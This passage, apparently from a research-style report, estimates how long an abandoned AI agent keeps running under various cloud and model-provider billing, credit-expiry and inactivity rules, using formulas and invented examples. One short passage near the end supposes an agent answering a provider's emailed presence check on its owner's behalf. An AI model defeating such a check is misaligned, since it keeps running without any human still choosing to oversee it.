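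The example agent's nightly summary would fit within those limits if ChatGPT can read the websites on its list. If the owner set it up as a task on Plus and then stopped paying, it might still be running a year later, even without a working card. An hourly check of the same websites would no longer be allowed. OpenAI doesn't explain how it handles tasks that exceed the new plan's limits, so it might pause all of them or only the surplus.

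### When the user is absent

OpenAI says that inactive tasks may pause automatically, but it doesn't define "inactive" or say how long it waits. The word could describe a task that has stopped producing anything or a user who has stopped opening ChatGPT. The Decoder takes it to mean the user, which is plausible because a task that runs every night is itself active.

If The Decoder is right, a scheduled task can stop just because its owner has stopped looking at it, even if the payment card still works. An ordinary host can't easily apply such a rule, but OpenAI can tell when nobody has looked at a task's reports because it also runs the app where the owner would read them.

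Even then, an owner may use ChatGPT every day for other things and never look at the task. OpenAI doesn't say whether that owner counts as inactive.

OpenAI has no published rule for pausing a dot when its user is absent. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users can pause a dot at any time and that it can make progress between conversations. Pausing such an assistant after a weekend without contact would be odd, but pausing it after several months would be reasonable. OpenAI could introduce such a pause without changing the price or the contract.

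If nothing pauses it, a dot could keep running for years after its owner loses interest. A flat $20 monthly charge is much more like the subscriptions that Einav and colleagues studied than a cloud bill is, so their range of attention rates should apply with fewer adjustments. But an owner who has forgotten the dot may still want ChatGPT. They can notice the charge every month and sensibly keep paying, and the dot stays on because it comes with the plan.

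Requests for permission may stop these agents before any billing rule does. A scheduled task may need the user's approval to send a message or change something in another app, and it then pauses until the user responds. Archiving or deleting a task's chat can also pause the task, so an owner could stop a forgotten task by tidying up old conversations. A task that only reads websites and writes summaries shouldn't need approval, but one that emails its summary to colleagues could stop on the first night its owner isn't there to approve the email.

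## Prepaid balances, free credit and automatic reloading

Anyone who knows a prepaid account's balance, the credit's expiry date and the agent's daily spending can calculate the last day the agent will run. If the account is postpaid, how long the agent runs after a failed charge depends on the provider.

### The balance formula

Prepaid service ends when the balance reaches zero or when the credit expires, whichever comes first. If B is the balance, r is the agent's spending per day and E is the number of days until the credit expires, the remaining time T in days is

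T = min(B/r, E)

If an agent has $60 of new credit that expires after a year and spends $1.50 a day, the credit lasts 40 days, so T is 40. At $0.10 a day, the credit would last 600 days, but it expires on day 365. By then the agent has spent $36.50, and the provider keeps the other $23.50.

An agent with $60 of credit will use it up before it expires only if it spends more than B/E, or about 16 cents a day. At lower spending, the credit expires first, and a bigger deposit doesn't keep the agent running longer. Google lets customers prepay up to $5,000 for its Gemini models, which would pay for almost 14 years of the example agent's calls at $1 a day. But the credit would expire after one year, and the agent would stop with $4,635 unspent.

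Each credit purchase expires after a year, so an agent can run for at most a year after the last purchase. If an owner buys credit in January and stops paying attention in April, the agent can run for at most about nine more months, however much credit is left.

### Google's prepaid credit

Google's minimum purchase for the Gemini API was $5 in October 2026, down from $10 in August. The credit expires 12 months after purchase, or earlier if the customer's agreement with Google ends, according to Google's *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms*. Google refunds unused credit when an eligible customer switches to postpaid billing, but the customer has to make the switch by hand, so an absent owner won't get the money back. A customer who closes the account for any other reason forfeits the credit.

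Google also offers a free tier with limited use of some models, but a project that runs out of credit doesn't return to it automatically. Even if the example agent's usage fit within the free limits, it would get payment errors until somebody disabled billing on the project.

According to Google's *Split charging cycles for online billing accounts*, every self-service customer has a postpaid payments account, and Gemini customers may also have a prepaid one. If the prepaid balance runs out, only the Gemini service stops, but a problem with the postpaid account can stop all of the customer's services.

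The problems Google listed in August 2026 include an invalid or expired payment method as well as overdue bills. An owner might buy $365 of Gemini credit, leave auto-reload off, rent the server elsewhere and owe Google nothing. If the card expires in month five, Google's wording would apparently allow it to suspend the account with seven months of credit left. Google seems unlikely to do this when it has no bill to collect, but its prepaid credit is not fully independent of the card.

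Google applies any eligible Google Cloud credit before the prepaid balance, but only while the prepaid balance is above zero. On a plain reading, an agent with a large grant and a $5 prepaid purchase could run on the grant for a year and then stop, even with grant credit left, because the unused $5 had expired.

Google is moving existing postpaid Gemini accounts to prepaid billing, and it tells customers to switch and buy credit before the date in their account notice to avoid interruptions. If an owner doesn't read the notice and so does neither, an agent that depends on the account would probably stop on that date, even with a working card and no unpaid bills. The change covers only the Gemini API, so a server on the same Google account would keep running and Google would keep charging the card for it.

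### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are similar to Google's, except for the default auto-reload setting. OpenAI turns auto-reload on by default, but Anthropic customers have to turn it on.

Suppose someone sets up an agent that spends $1 a day and then forgets about it. If they accepted OpenAI's default first purchase of $10 and clicked through the remaining screens, the agent would keep running until a reload failed, which may take years. If they instead bought $10 of credit from Anthropic and ignored the other settings, the agent would stop after ten days.

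| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-reload | On by default at setup | Off until the customer turns it on | Optional |
| Credit expires | One year after purchase, or 180 days in Japan | One year after purchase | 12 months after purchase |
| Refund of unused credit | Only in exceptional cases, such as a billing error | None | Only on a switch to postpaid billing |

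The OpenAI and Anthropic terms date from November 2026. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* let OpenAI set a different expiry period at the time of purchase. The 180-day limit applies to credit that customers in Japan buy after 13 November 2026. A customer there who buys $60 of credit and uses $0.10 a day will have spent $18 after 180 days, and loses the remaining $42 when the credit expires.

According to Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credit also expires immediately if the customer closes the account. When a customer cancels an OpenAI billing plan, OpenAI turns off auto-reload but lets the customer use the remaining credit. If an owner cancels with $130 in the account and assumes the agent has stopped, an agent that spends $1 a day may keep running for another 130 days.

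According to Anthropic, its Max, Ultra and Team plans also include monthly API credit for customers who link their API account to the plan. Anthropic applies this credit before any the customer has bought, and whatever is left expires at the end of the billing cycle. An agent that uses less than the monthly credit could run for as long as the subscription renews, without the owner buying API credit.

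A different kind of credit lets subscribers keep using Claude, including the programming agent Claude Code, after they reach their plan's limits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* says that credit bought on or after 7 December 2026 generally expires after 12 months. Credit from before that date never expires, which removes E from the formula, so $60 could last 600 days at $0.10 a day. But the credit works only with an active paid plan, and the plan needs a working card.

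### How auto-reload changes the calculation

With auto-reload on, the formula gives only the time until the next purchase. Each reload adds credit with a new expiry date, so the account behaves like one that renews automatically, and how long it lasts again depends on the card. A customer who turns on auto-reload at Anthropic authorizes recurring charges until they opt out, which an absent owner won't do.

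In Google's example, a customer automatically adds $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. If the example agent has these settings, starts with $130 and spends $1 a day, its balance falls below $30 after about 100 days. Google Cloud then charges the card $100, and does so again about every 100 days.

If a reload fails, the agent still has the last $30, which pays for 30 days of calls. With a $5 trigger, it would have only five days. The trigger level therefore works like the grace period on a postpaid account, except that the owner chooses it.

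The wait is longer when measured from the day the card stops working, because nobody tries to charge it until the balance is low. The agent has 30 days left if the card fails just before a reload and 130 days if it fails just after one.

| Daily spending | Time between charges | Time left after a failed reload | Time left after the card stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 days | 30 days | 30 to 130 days, 80 on average |
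| $1.50 | 67 days | 20 days | 20 to 87 days, 53 on average |

An owner who is charged only every 100 days would take about 18 months to notice the agent, at the average attention rate of 18% per charge. A $100 charge stands out more than a $15 one, so the owner may notice sooner.

Expiry matters again for an agent that spends very little. Suppose it starts with $100 and spends $0.10 a day. After a year it has used $36.50, and the remaining $63.50 expires. The zero balance is below the $30 trigger, so auto-reload presumably buys another $100, and the owner pays $100 a year for $36.50 of use. If that yearly charge fails, the agent stops the same day because no credit is left.

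Disputing a reload with the bank may not stop the agent either. OpenAI removes the disputed amount from the customer's credit. If that takes the balance below the trigger and auto-reload is still on, the system might try the card again. OpenAI's billing guide doesn't cover this case, and the company may well block such accounts.

### Monthly limits

A monthly limit on use can interrupt an agent that still has credit, and a monthly limit on reloading can stop auto-reload from buying more.

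OpenAI and Google let customers cap how much auto-reload can charge in a month. If the example agent's owner sets this cap at $20 at OpenAI, the agent, which needs about $30 a month, first uses up any spare balance. After that, it runs for about 20 days of each month, stops, and starts again when the new month allows more reloads. Somebody who checked on the 25th could easily conclude that the agent had stopped for good.

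The providers also cap how much a customer can use in a month, mainly based on how much the customer has already paid. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* page listed caps of $500 to $200,000 for paid accounts. Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed the same range in December 2026, although new customers may start lower. Google's caps start at $250 and rise to between $20,000 and $100,000.

The example agent spends $30 a month, far below all of these limits. If a fault made it repeat its calls all night, a new Google account could reach the $250 cap, and Google would pause the service until the first of the next month. Anthropic does the same at its cap. With either company, a program that keeps trying every night would resume without help when the pause ended, and would overspend again if nobody had fixed the fault.

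These caps also rise without any action by the owner. OpenAI raises a customer's cap to $5,000 a month once total credit purchases reach $100, and to $200,000 once they reach $500. The example agent, buying about $30 of credit a month, would reach $100 in its fourth month and $500 in its 17th. An agent that goes wrong in its second year could therefore spend far more than one that goes wrong in its first week, unless the card or the owner's own limit stops it.

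Owners can set stricter limits on use at all three companies. At OpenAI, the owner must choose to enforce the limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a hard limit, which makes requests fail, from an alert, which only sends a message.

### Trial credit

Free credit for new customers follows the same formula, but a small agent nearly always reaches the time limit before it spends the credit. The example agent's $15 server costs about 50 cents a day. Azure's $200 trial credit would cover that for 400 days, but Microsoft disables the subscription after 30 days. Google's $300 welcome credit would last 600 days, but it expires within 90 days.

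What happens when free credit runs out matters more than the amount of credit. Azure's trial has a spending limit that stops the service when the credit is gone, and nothing can run again until the customer upgrades. If an owner loses interest during the trial, any agent they leave running will therefore stop within a month.

If a customer opens their first Google Cloud billing account through AI Studio, the website where developers set up Gemini, Google automatically charges their payment method for any use after the welcome credit runs out or expires. The credit doesn't cover the Gemini API, so the customer pays for model calls from the start. If the customer abandoned a running agent in the first week, its other cloud use would begin to cost money in the fourth month, and the charges could continue for years.

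New customers on Amazon's AWS free tier choose between a free plan and a paid plan. On the paid plan, AWS starts charging ordinary prices after six months or when the credit is gone, and it notes that the account stays open. This implies that a free-plan account closes at that point, though the AWS guide to unexpected charges doesn't say so explicitly.

| Trial | Time limit | If the owner does nothing |
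|---|---|---|
| Azure free account | 30 days | The agent stops |
| Google Cloud, opened through AI Studio | 90 days | The card starts paying |
| AWS, Paid plan | Six months | The card starts paying |
| AWS, free plan | Probably six months | The agent probably stops |

If the owner of an Azure trial removes the spending limit, Microsoft converts the trial to an open-ended pay-as-you-go account when it ends. Upgrading later can also restart a forgotten agent, because Azure turns the disabled resources back on and charges for them. Someone who upgrades to start a new project may not realize that the old one is running again.

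Azure also applies spending limits to credit that comes with some software subscriptions, such as Visual Studio Enterprise, a package for professional programmers. When the credit runs out, Azure disables the account for the rest of the billing period. A server that costs slightly more than the credit could shut down near the end of each period and come back at the start of the next, if it restarts automatically.

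### Reserved machines

Large cloud providers give discounts to customers who commit to a machine, or to a certain amount of computing, for one or three years. AWS calls these commitments Reserved Instances and Savings Plans. Customers can pay the full price upfront, which seems to be a way to keep an agent running for three years without a working card.

Reserving a machine on AWS probably doesn't protect it from suspension. A reservation changes the machine's price, but the machine still belongs to an ordinary account with other charges, such as storage and network traffic. If payment for one of those charges fails, AWS can suspend the account. AWS's published description of a suspended account includes no exception for reserved machines.

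Suppose an owner pays $360 on 1 January 2027 to reserve a server for three years, and the disk costs another $1 a month. (These prices are invented.) The card fails on 1 March 2028, and AWS suspends the account two weeks later over a $1 debt. The reservation has more than 21 months left, worth about $215, but the agent can't use them.

AWS has less reason to stop a machine the customer has already paid for, and an employee who looked at this account might leave it alone. But an automatic process probably handles a $1 debt, and there is no public evidence that it checks for reservations.

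AWS warns that customers who close their accounts will keep getting bills for Reserved Instances and Savings Plans until the term ends, so a customer who chose monthly payments could owe money for a server that no longer exists. It is less clear whether AWS keeps billing customers whose accounts it closed itself, since its contract lets it waive charges after a suspension.

A reservation should help an agent whose account has no other charges, because no bill could then go unpaid. Other charges are less likely with a yearly plan from a small host, since one payment usually covers the machine, its disk and its traffic. The remaining time is then the number of days left in the plan.

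When a reservation ends and the card still works, the machine can keep running, with AWS charging the ordinary price again. After a three-year reservation, the jump in the bill might be the first thing the owner notices.

### Spending past zero

Calls can still go through briefly after prepaid credit runs out because the provider takes time to measure each call, calculate its price and subtract it from the balance. The agent can make more calls during this delay, which Google attributes to the complexity of its billing systems. Checking the exact balance before every call would reduce the problem but would presumably make each call slower.

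The overrun is roughly the spending rate times the billing delay. Google says billing data in AI Studio can lag by up to about 10 minutes. An agent that spread $1 evenly over the day would overspend by less than a cent in that time. The example agent makes all its calls in one burst each night, so it might finish its last summary even with only a few cents in the account. A faulty program that spends $100 an hour could go about $17 below zero.

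The delay may sometimes be much longer. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says accounts can run below zero for hours. This is one person's claim, and OpenAI gives no figure, but it warns customers not to rely on the balance as an instant cutoff. For an account spending $100 an hour, a three-hour delay would cost $300.

Limits on use have the same weakness. OpenAI says spending can slightly exceed a hard limit while the change spreads through its systems. Google warns that long-running jobs, including agent sessions, can exceed a project's spending cap. For a small agent, the delay adds a few minutes or perhaps one more night to T. It matters mainly to an owner relying on the balance to contain a malfunctioning program.

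## Rules against inactive accounts, and why a running agent can escape them

A dormancy rule lets a provider block or delete an account for lack of use, even if the account has a working card and no debts. Whether the rule applies to an account running a forgotten agent depends on how the provider measures use.

Some inactivity rules measure computing use, such as processor time, database requests or metered charges. Others count sign-ins, which normally require a person with a password. A few depend on whether a project still has an owner.

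To compare them, suppose the example agent now checks its websites every hour instead of every night, and nobody has signed in to any of its accounts for two years. The card still works, so no bill is overdue.

### Azure: any use is enough

Microsoft's twelve-month rule for unused Azure subscriptions doesn't apply to the agent's subscription, because the agent generates metered usage. Even an empty subscription lasts about 16 months, counting the notice period and the wait before deletion.

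Microsoft has a similar rule for billing accounts, which hold the payment details and invoices for one or more subscriptions. According to a copy of the rule on its Chinese documentation site, Microsoft treats a billing account as inactive only if it has had no usage, no sign-ins and no open support requests for at least 12 months. The owner has not signed in for two years, but the account still doesn't count as inactive because the agent keeps using it. Microsoft explicitly lists metered usage as something that keeps an account active.

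If Microsoft blocks a billing account, the customer can't add or transfer subscriptions. For most customers, Microsoft may then suspend the subscriptions and eventually terminate the account, with a notice before each step. Customers with a prepaid subscription set to auto-renew can keep using it until an event such as the expiry of the payment method, and Microsoft may delete it only after that.

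A company could therefore stop using a yearly Microsoft subscription, have its billing account blocked for inactivity and apparently still pay for the next renewal. If the card network passes on a new expiry date each time the bank renews the card, the subscription may continue for many years. An agent on an Azure machine would rarely have its account blocked for inactivity, because its own use keeps the account active.

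A limit much shorter than the 12 months in the published rules may apply to tenants, the directories in which Microsoft keeps an organization's user accounts. A Microsoft moderator told Chim (2026), in *Reactivate azure subscription*, that the company blocks logins to a tenant that has been inactive for over 200 days past the billing cycle, and permanently deletes the tenant 20 days later. The reference to the billing cycle suggests that the limit is for tenants whose owners no longer pay for anything, which would exclude the agent's tenant, but the moderator didn't define inactivity.

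Owners can also lock a billing account themselves, but this only prevents new purchases. Existing subscriptions stay active and keep adding charges, so an agent keeps running if its owner locks the account and then abandons it.

### Google Cloud: fees protect the agent

Google Cloud's contract has a shorter waiting period. Under its 2025 wording, Google may stop serving a project on 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project has incurred no fees and either the customer hasn't opened the admin console or the project has had no network activity.

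On a literal reading, the agent meets the first condition even though it sends requests over the network every hour, because the "or" means that the owner's absence from the console is enough. The agent escapes the rule only because it incurs fees. Google provides a small monthly amount of some cloud services for free, and an agent that stayed within that allowance could lose its service 90 days after the owner's last visit, however active it was.

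The Google Cloud (2021) contract had the same clause, and a clause on inactivity was still there in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas's comparison. The waiting period may have changed. Another ConductAtlas summary refers to "inactivity over six months", but its excerpt about 30 days of overdue payment also didn't match Google's contract. A longer period wouldn't affect an agent that pays.

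### A project without an owner

On Google Cloud, a project holds a customer's machines and data, and one or more Google accounts own it. If Google or the owner deletes the only owner's account, Google Cloud calls the project "orphaned". Nobody can open it, and Google immediately marks it for deletion unless an exception applies. Full deletion takes about 30 days, but Google deletes files in Cloud Storage much sooner.

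The exceptions cover projects that:

- show API activity in their logs
- have a link to a Cloud Billing account
- belong to an organization or are associated with a Google Workspace customer's domain
- have a live app on App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications
- hold certain time-limited quotas

An account needs to meet only one exception to be exempt from the inactivity rules. The example agent qualifies through its billing account, and probably also through its API activity if it keeps its notes in Google's storage.

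Google's rule on inactive personal accounts could in principle create such a project. Google may delete a personal account that nobody has used for two years, after sending warnings to the account and to any recovery address. Reading Gmail or searching while signed in counts as use, so an owner who has forgotten the agent but still does either won't lose the account under this rule. The rule doesn't apply to accounts that an employer or school set up.

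An account that its owner has completely abandoned may escape deletion too. Google exempts accounts with a current or ongoing purchase of a Google product, service or subscription. According to Android Central's *Google starts deleting old accounts very soon*, the exemption holds even if the user has died. Google doesn't mention Google Cloud by name in the policy, but a virtual machine that it bills every month fits the description well. The agent's monthly bill would then keep Google from deleting its owner's account.

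If the login disappeared anyway, for instance because the owner deleted it, the agent would probably keep running. Google says it shuts down workloads when it suspends a project for breaking its rules, but it doesn't say this about orphaned projects. It also explains how a billing administrator can stop the charges on an orphaned project, which would be unnecessary if the charges stopped by themselves.

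Google doesn't say whether it keeps charging the card if the deleted login was also the billing account's only administrator. If it does, the agent still has a working card and an hourly schedule, and no user can turn it off through the console. It could then run only as long as that card worked, because nobody could enter a new one.

A project stops running sooner if its owner is banned than if its owner disappears. If Google suspends a project's sole owner for breaking its terms, it also suspends the project and shuts down its workloads. After nine months, Google marks the suspended project for deletion.

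A relative or colleague who wants to stop an orphaned agent can disable billing on its project if they are also a billing administrator. Otherwise, they have to ask Google's support staff for access and prove ownership with details such as the project's creation date and the names of its resources. Cancelling the card may be easier, but the agent would keep running through the grace period.

### Free plans that measure use

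Free plans have much stricter rules, and some of them would stop even an agent that works every hour. (The agent would still need a paid or free source of model calls.)

Oracle's cloud includes virtual machines that are free with no time limit. According to Oracle's *Always Free Resources*, the company may reclaim a free machine that is idle over seven days. A machine is idle if its 95th-percentile processor use, its network use and, on machines with Arm processors, its memory use are all below 20%. A June 2026 discussion, *Oracle Cloud halving always free resources on the 15th June*, repeats these thresholds.

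The 95th percentile is the level that processor use stays below 95% of the time. To pass, the machine must use at least 20% of its processor for about 5% of the week, which is 8.4 hours, or an average of three minutes an hour. The example agent's hourly check might take four minutes, but the agent spends nearly all of it waiting for web pages and for the model company's replies. The heavy computing happens on the model company's machines, so the agent's own machine looks idle.

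The network threshold won't help either. Oracle's smaller free machines have a connection of up to 50 megabits per second, and 20% of that is 10 megabits per second, or about 108 gigabytes a day, far more than a list of websites contains.

Oracle counts a machine as idle only if it falls below every threshold that applies to it, and an agent is most likely to avoid this through its memory use. On an Arm machine with 12 gigabytes of memory, the operating system and the agent would have to fill 2.4 gigabytes. On one with 2 gigabytes, they would have to fill only 0.4, which is quite likely. An agent may therefore lose a large machine when it would have kept a small one.

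In *OCI wants to reclaim my idle Always Free instances*, a post on Oracle's forum, a customer reports a warning about two machines that ran 24 hours a day. Oracle had sent a similar warning about three months earlier and then removed the machines on the announced date. This is one person's report, but it fits the published thresholds, which are based on how heavily a machine is used, not how long it has been on.

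Oracle's *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ* also has a rule for whole accounts. Oracle may treat an account left idle for 30 days or more as abandoned, and may suspend or terminate it. The FAQ doesn't define "idle". Oracle may also check from time to time that the customer's card is valid, even though it charges nothing. The FAQ doesn't state what happens if a check fails, but a free machine may still partly depend on the card.

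Providers can also reduce what they offer free customers. On 15 June 2026 Oracle halved its free allowance of Arm machines, from 4 processor units and 24 gigabytes of memory to 2 and 12, without announcing it. According to InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026), machines on free accounts that exceed the new limit shut down and stay off until the user resizes them by hand. An unattended agent on such a machine would therefore stop running even though it had broken no inactivity rule.

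Database hosts tend to set activity thresholds that a small agent can meet. Supabase pauses free projects after seven days of low activity, but a few database requests each day typically prevent this, according to Supabase's *Project Pausing*. An agent that saves its notes there every hour makes at least 24 requests a day, which should be enough. The original nightly version might only read its notes once and write them once, which could be too few. The owner would get a warning about a week before the pause and could restore the project for up to a year afterwards.

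Neo4j, another database company, pauses its free databases after only three days. In *Aura Free Instance Pause Change*, Aman Singh tells Cheyunski that an application that queries the database every day keeps it live. The hourly agent's routine queries do this.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, will also run a program on a schedule. People can use this as a free host for a small agent. GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow* warns that scheduled jobs in a public repository stop automatically after 60 days without repository activity, "to prevent unnecessary workflow runs". (The page belongs to a version of GitHub's self-hosted software that the company discontinued in April 2026.)

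Running the job evidently doesn't count as repository activity, or the rule would never apply to a job that runs every day. An agent that runs hourly and emails its summaries would stop after 60 days, or about 1,440 runs. If it saved each summary in the repository, it would probably keep running, though GitHub's warning doesn't define "activity".

### Free plans that look for the owner

Appwrite supplies apps with databases, user logins and scheduled functions. Under its *Free plan update* (February 2026), Appwrite pauses a free project after seven consecutive days without development activity in its console, the website where developers manage their projects. Scheduled functions stop during a pause, so if the example agent ran there as an hourly function, it would run 168 times after its owner's last development activity in the console and then stop.

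Since June, Appwrite's policy has also been to permanently delete free projects that stay paused for 90 days, after alerting their owners by email (*Paused free projects are deleted after 90 days*, 2026). The deletion would come about 97 days after the last development activity.

Replit, a website for writing and hosting programs, allows a longer absence. Under its *Account Inactivity* policy, it may terminate a free account after a year without a login, which also deletes the account's apps.

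A sign-in rule can affect just one part of an agent's work. An agent might post its summaries to a free account on Confluence, Atlassian's product for shared documents. A volunteer on Atlassian's forum told gerket (2026), in *Does API usage count towards account activity to keep Free Tier alive?*, that API activity typically doesn't count as use of a free subscription. The rule, as gerket understands it, is that somebody must sign in at least every 40 days. The agent could write a new page every hour and still lose the account, while its machine kept running elsewhere.

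PythonAnywhere, which hosts Python programs, asks its free users directly whether to keep their programs running. In the original system, described in its *Webapps and scheduled task expiries*, the company emails the owner every three months about a web app and every four weeks about a scheduled task. If the owner doesn't click a link to keep the program running, it stops, but the company keeps the files and settings, and the owner can log in and restart it.

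PythonAnywhere announced tighter limits for new users from January 2026. Their unused web apps would expire after one month, and scheduled tasks would require a paid plan. Older free accounts still have one daily scheduled task, according to PythonAnywhere's *Free Accounts Features*.

| Rule | What the provider measures | Waiting period | Does it catch the hourly agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure subscription or billing account | Any use | 12 months | No |
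| Google Cloud contract | Console visits or network activity, together with fees | 60 days in the 2025 wording | No, while it incurs fees |
| Google Cloud orphaned project | Whether an owner exists | None | No, while it has a billing account |
| Google personal account | Use while signed in | 2 years | Probably not, while the owner pays for Google Cloud |
| Oracle free machine | Processor, network and sometimes memory use | 7 days | Probably, unless it fills enough memory |
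| Supabase free project | Database requests | 7 days | No |
| Neo4j free database | Database queries | 3 days | No |
| GitHub scheduled job in a public repository | Repository activity | 60 days | Yes, unless it saves its work there |
| Appwrite free project | Work in the console | 7 days | Yes |
| PythonAnywhere free web app (new users) | Renewal by the owner | 1 month | Yes |
| Replit free account | Logins | 1 year | Yes |

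Supabase, Appwrite and Replit all exempt paying customers from their rules against inactive accounts. If an owner upgrades to a paid plan and then forgets the agent, the one rule that would have stopped it no longer applies, and how long it runs depends on how long the owner's card can be charged.

### Security and cost

Google, like Microsoft, gives security as the reason for its rule. According to Tech.co's *Google Deleted Millions of Accounts Last Year*, Google wants to reduce the risk from fraudsters, who are more likely to target inactive accounts.

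This reasoning applies at least as well to an abandoned agent that is still running. Nobody reads its security alerts, and possibly nobody installs its updates. Its machine holds a key to the model account, which charges a card, so it offers an intruder more than an empty subscription does. A rule based on use also doesn't distinguish the owner's activity from an intruder's, so an intruder who used the machine to send spam would help keep the account active.

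Cost explains the pattern better, at least on free plans. Appwrite, Supabase and Neo4j all say they pause free projects to save money or server capacity. But a host has little commercial reason to look for the owner of an abandoned paid machine, because it earns the host $15 a month and generates no support requests.

### Asking whether anybody is there

A provider could instead require a person to confirm that they still want the account, as PythonAnywhere does, and apply the rule to paying customers too. PythonAnywhere started sending its emails because activity was a poor measure of whether an account was still wanted. Search engines and other crawlers visit every free website, so even unwanted sites looked active. The company also couldn't tell which scheduled tasks still mattered to their owners. The example agent poses the same problem, because its hourly summaries produce the same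 traffic whether or not anyone reads them.

Such a rule would greatly reduce how long an abandoned agent runs. If the host checked with the owner every three months and stopped the machine when nobody answered, the agent would run for about three months after the owner's last reply. Under the payment rules alone, it could run for years.

The main objection to these rules is that an owner can be inactive without having abandoned the account. Cheyunski asked Neo4j to wait seven days instead of three, partly because people go on holiday. In *Project paused despite active use*, an Appwrite customer reports that a pause took down a live website, which was still down more than ten minutes after they pressed the restore button. Many useful systems run for years without anyone touching them, and the people who depend on them may not get the provider's emails.

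As an invented example, suppose a host has 10,000 paid agents, 500 of them abandoned. Every quarter it emails all the owners and stops the agents of those who don't reply. If 1% of the other 9,500 owners miss the email, the first round stops 500 abandoned agents and 95 wanted ones. The second round stops perhaps 50 newly abandoned agents and about 95 more wanted ones. Most of the benefit comes in the first round, but the mistakes continue every quarter. The host also loses $90,000 a year in revenue from the first 500 abandoned agents, at $15 a month each.

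A host could reduce the harm by asking once a year, trying several addresses and pausing the machine without deleting anything. Google already does something similar when somebody asks for access to a project whose owners don't respond. Its support staff write to every registered owner at every known address and wait at least 72 hours for a reply to each attempt, up to a week in total. A week would be far too short for a routine check on paying customers, but the same steps could work over two or three months.

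The case for a compulsory check seems weak for a small agent that only writes summaries, because the main damage is a wasted $45 a month. It is stronger for an agent that can message strangers or spend money, since its mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to take the risk. Hosts can't easily tell these agents apart, but owners know which kind they have and can already set up a rough version of the check. They can buy prepaid model credit and leave auto-reload off, so the agent stops when the credit runs out unless somebody buys more.

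Clicking an emailed link is also becoming weaker evidence that a person is present. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox could click the link itself, perhaps because the owner once told it to deal with routine account notices. To be sure of reaching a human, a provider would need a check that is harder to delegate, such as a phone call or a new card confirmation from the bank. But more owners who still want their agents would fail to complete that check.

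## Estimating how long an unattended agent survives

An abandoned agent stops when the first account it can't run without shuts down. Each account lasts as long as its payments continue, plus the grace period, so the agent's estimated lifetime is the shortest of these times.

### The formula

For one account, let N be the time until the owner notices the charges and cancels, C the time until a charge fails because of the card, and M the time until a charge fails because the money behind the card has run out. All three start at the attention lapse. Payments continue for

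P = min(N, C, M)

and the account survives for

S = P + g

where g is the grace period. If the owner cancels, there is no unpaid bill and g is zero. The agent needs all of its essential accounts, so its own survival time A is the shortest of theirs:

A = min(S₁, S₂, …)

A prepaid account without auto-reload lasts until the balance runs out, the credit expires or the owner closes it, whichever comes first. It has practically no grace period. With auto-reload, the credit left after a failed reload takes the place of the grace period, g.

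C ends at the first failed charge, which can come weeks after the card stops working. If a bank blocks a card on 2 March and the host charges it on the first of each month, no charge fails until 1 April.

Each extra account an agent needs shortens the agent's expected life if that account can fail independently of the others. Suppose an agent needs three accounts, the owner pays for them with three different cards, and each card has a 2% chance of failing in any month. One such account would last 50 months on average, but the agent would last only 17. If the owner paid for all three with the same card, the agent's average would be 50 months. Spreading the payments over several cards therefore makes an unattended agent more fragile, unless the providers also have backup cards to charge.

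### Five cases

The cases below use the example agent, which costs $15 a month for hosting and $1 a day for model calls. Except in the first case, the model account is set to buy $30 of credit with the same card whenever its balance falls to $10. The host's grace period is 14 days, which is a guess.

| Case | What stops the agent | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 of model credit, no auto-reload | The credit runs out | 60 days | 10 days to 1 year |
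| Card expires in 14 months, no update | The host suspends the account | 14½ months if the owner never looks | 1 to about 20 months |
| Card updates itself, owner forgets | The owner notices | 5.6 to 22 months on average | 1 month to more than 4 years |
| Owner dead, card bill paid from a $20,000 bank account | The money runs out, then the issuer blocks the card | 20 to 26 months | 1 month to about 5 years |
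| Company pays a departed employee's bill | Somebody questions the charge, or the company card expires | About 20 months | 1 month to as long as the company lasts |

These are illustrations with invented inputs. Nobody has measured these times for real agents.

### Prepaid credit without auto-reload

If an owner buys $60 of model credit on 1 January 2027 and never looks at the agent again, the credit runs out around 1 March. The shortest estimate assumes a $10 purchase, and the longest assumes the credit lasts until it expires after one year.

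The main uncertainty is the spending rate. The credit lasts 50 days if the websites on the agent's list grow and raise the cost of the calls to $1.20 a day, and 120 days if the model company halves its prices.

The host account hardly matters here. If the owner has paid the host for three years in advance, the host account survives for 1,095 days, but the model account survives for only 60. A is therefore 60 days, and for the other 1,035 days the machine keeps running but receives only error messages. Choosing a more lenient host would not extend the agent's life, but buying $365 of model credit would extend it sixfold.

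If the host charges $15 a month instead, the owner keeps paying for a machine that does nothing useful. With a constant attention rate λ, an owner who hasn't noticed by March will take another 1/λ months on average to notice. In that time, the owner wastes about $83 if λ is 0.18, the average in the subscription study by Einav and colleagues, and about $333 if λ is 0.045, the lowest rate they found.

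### A card that expires after 14 months

In this example, an owner stops paying attention on 1 January 2027, with auto-reload on and a card that expires at the end of February 2028. The host never gets the new expiry date, so the bank declines the charge on 1 March 2028. With a 14-day grace period, the host suspends the account on 15 March.

The model account is running out of credit at the same time. If it holds $22 on 1 March, it reaches $10 on the 13th, the reload fails, and the credit runs out on the 23rd. The host stops the agent before then, but even if the host allowed a 60-day grace period, the agent would stop on 23 March. The model account lasts between 10 and 40 days after the card fails, depending on when the last reload happened.

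If the bank accepts the old expiry date for six more charges, all of this would be delayed until September, or later if it accepts more.

The owner may also notice before the card expires. The chance of getting through 14 months without a decision is about 6% at λ = 0.18 and 52% at 0.045. The average time that payments continue, when a card is due to fail after n months, is

(1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ) / λ

which gives 5.2 months at the higher rate and 10.6 at the lower one. It is tempting to skip this step and compare the averages directly: at the lower rate the owner takes 22 months to notice, the card fails after 14, so payments continue for 14. That overstates the answer by more than three months, because it ignores the owners who notice early.

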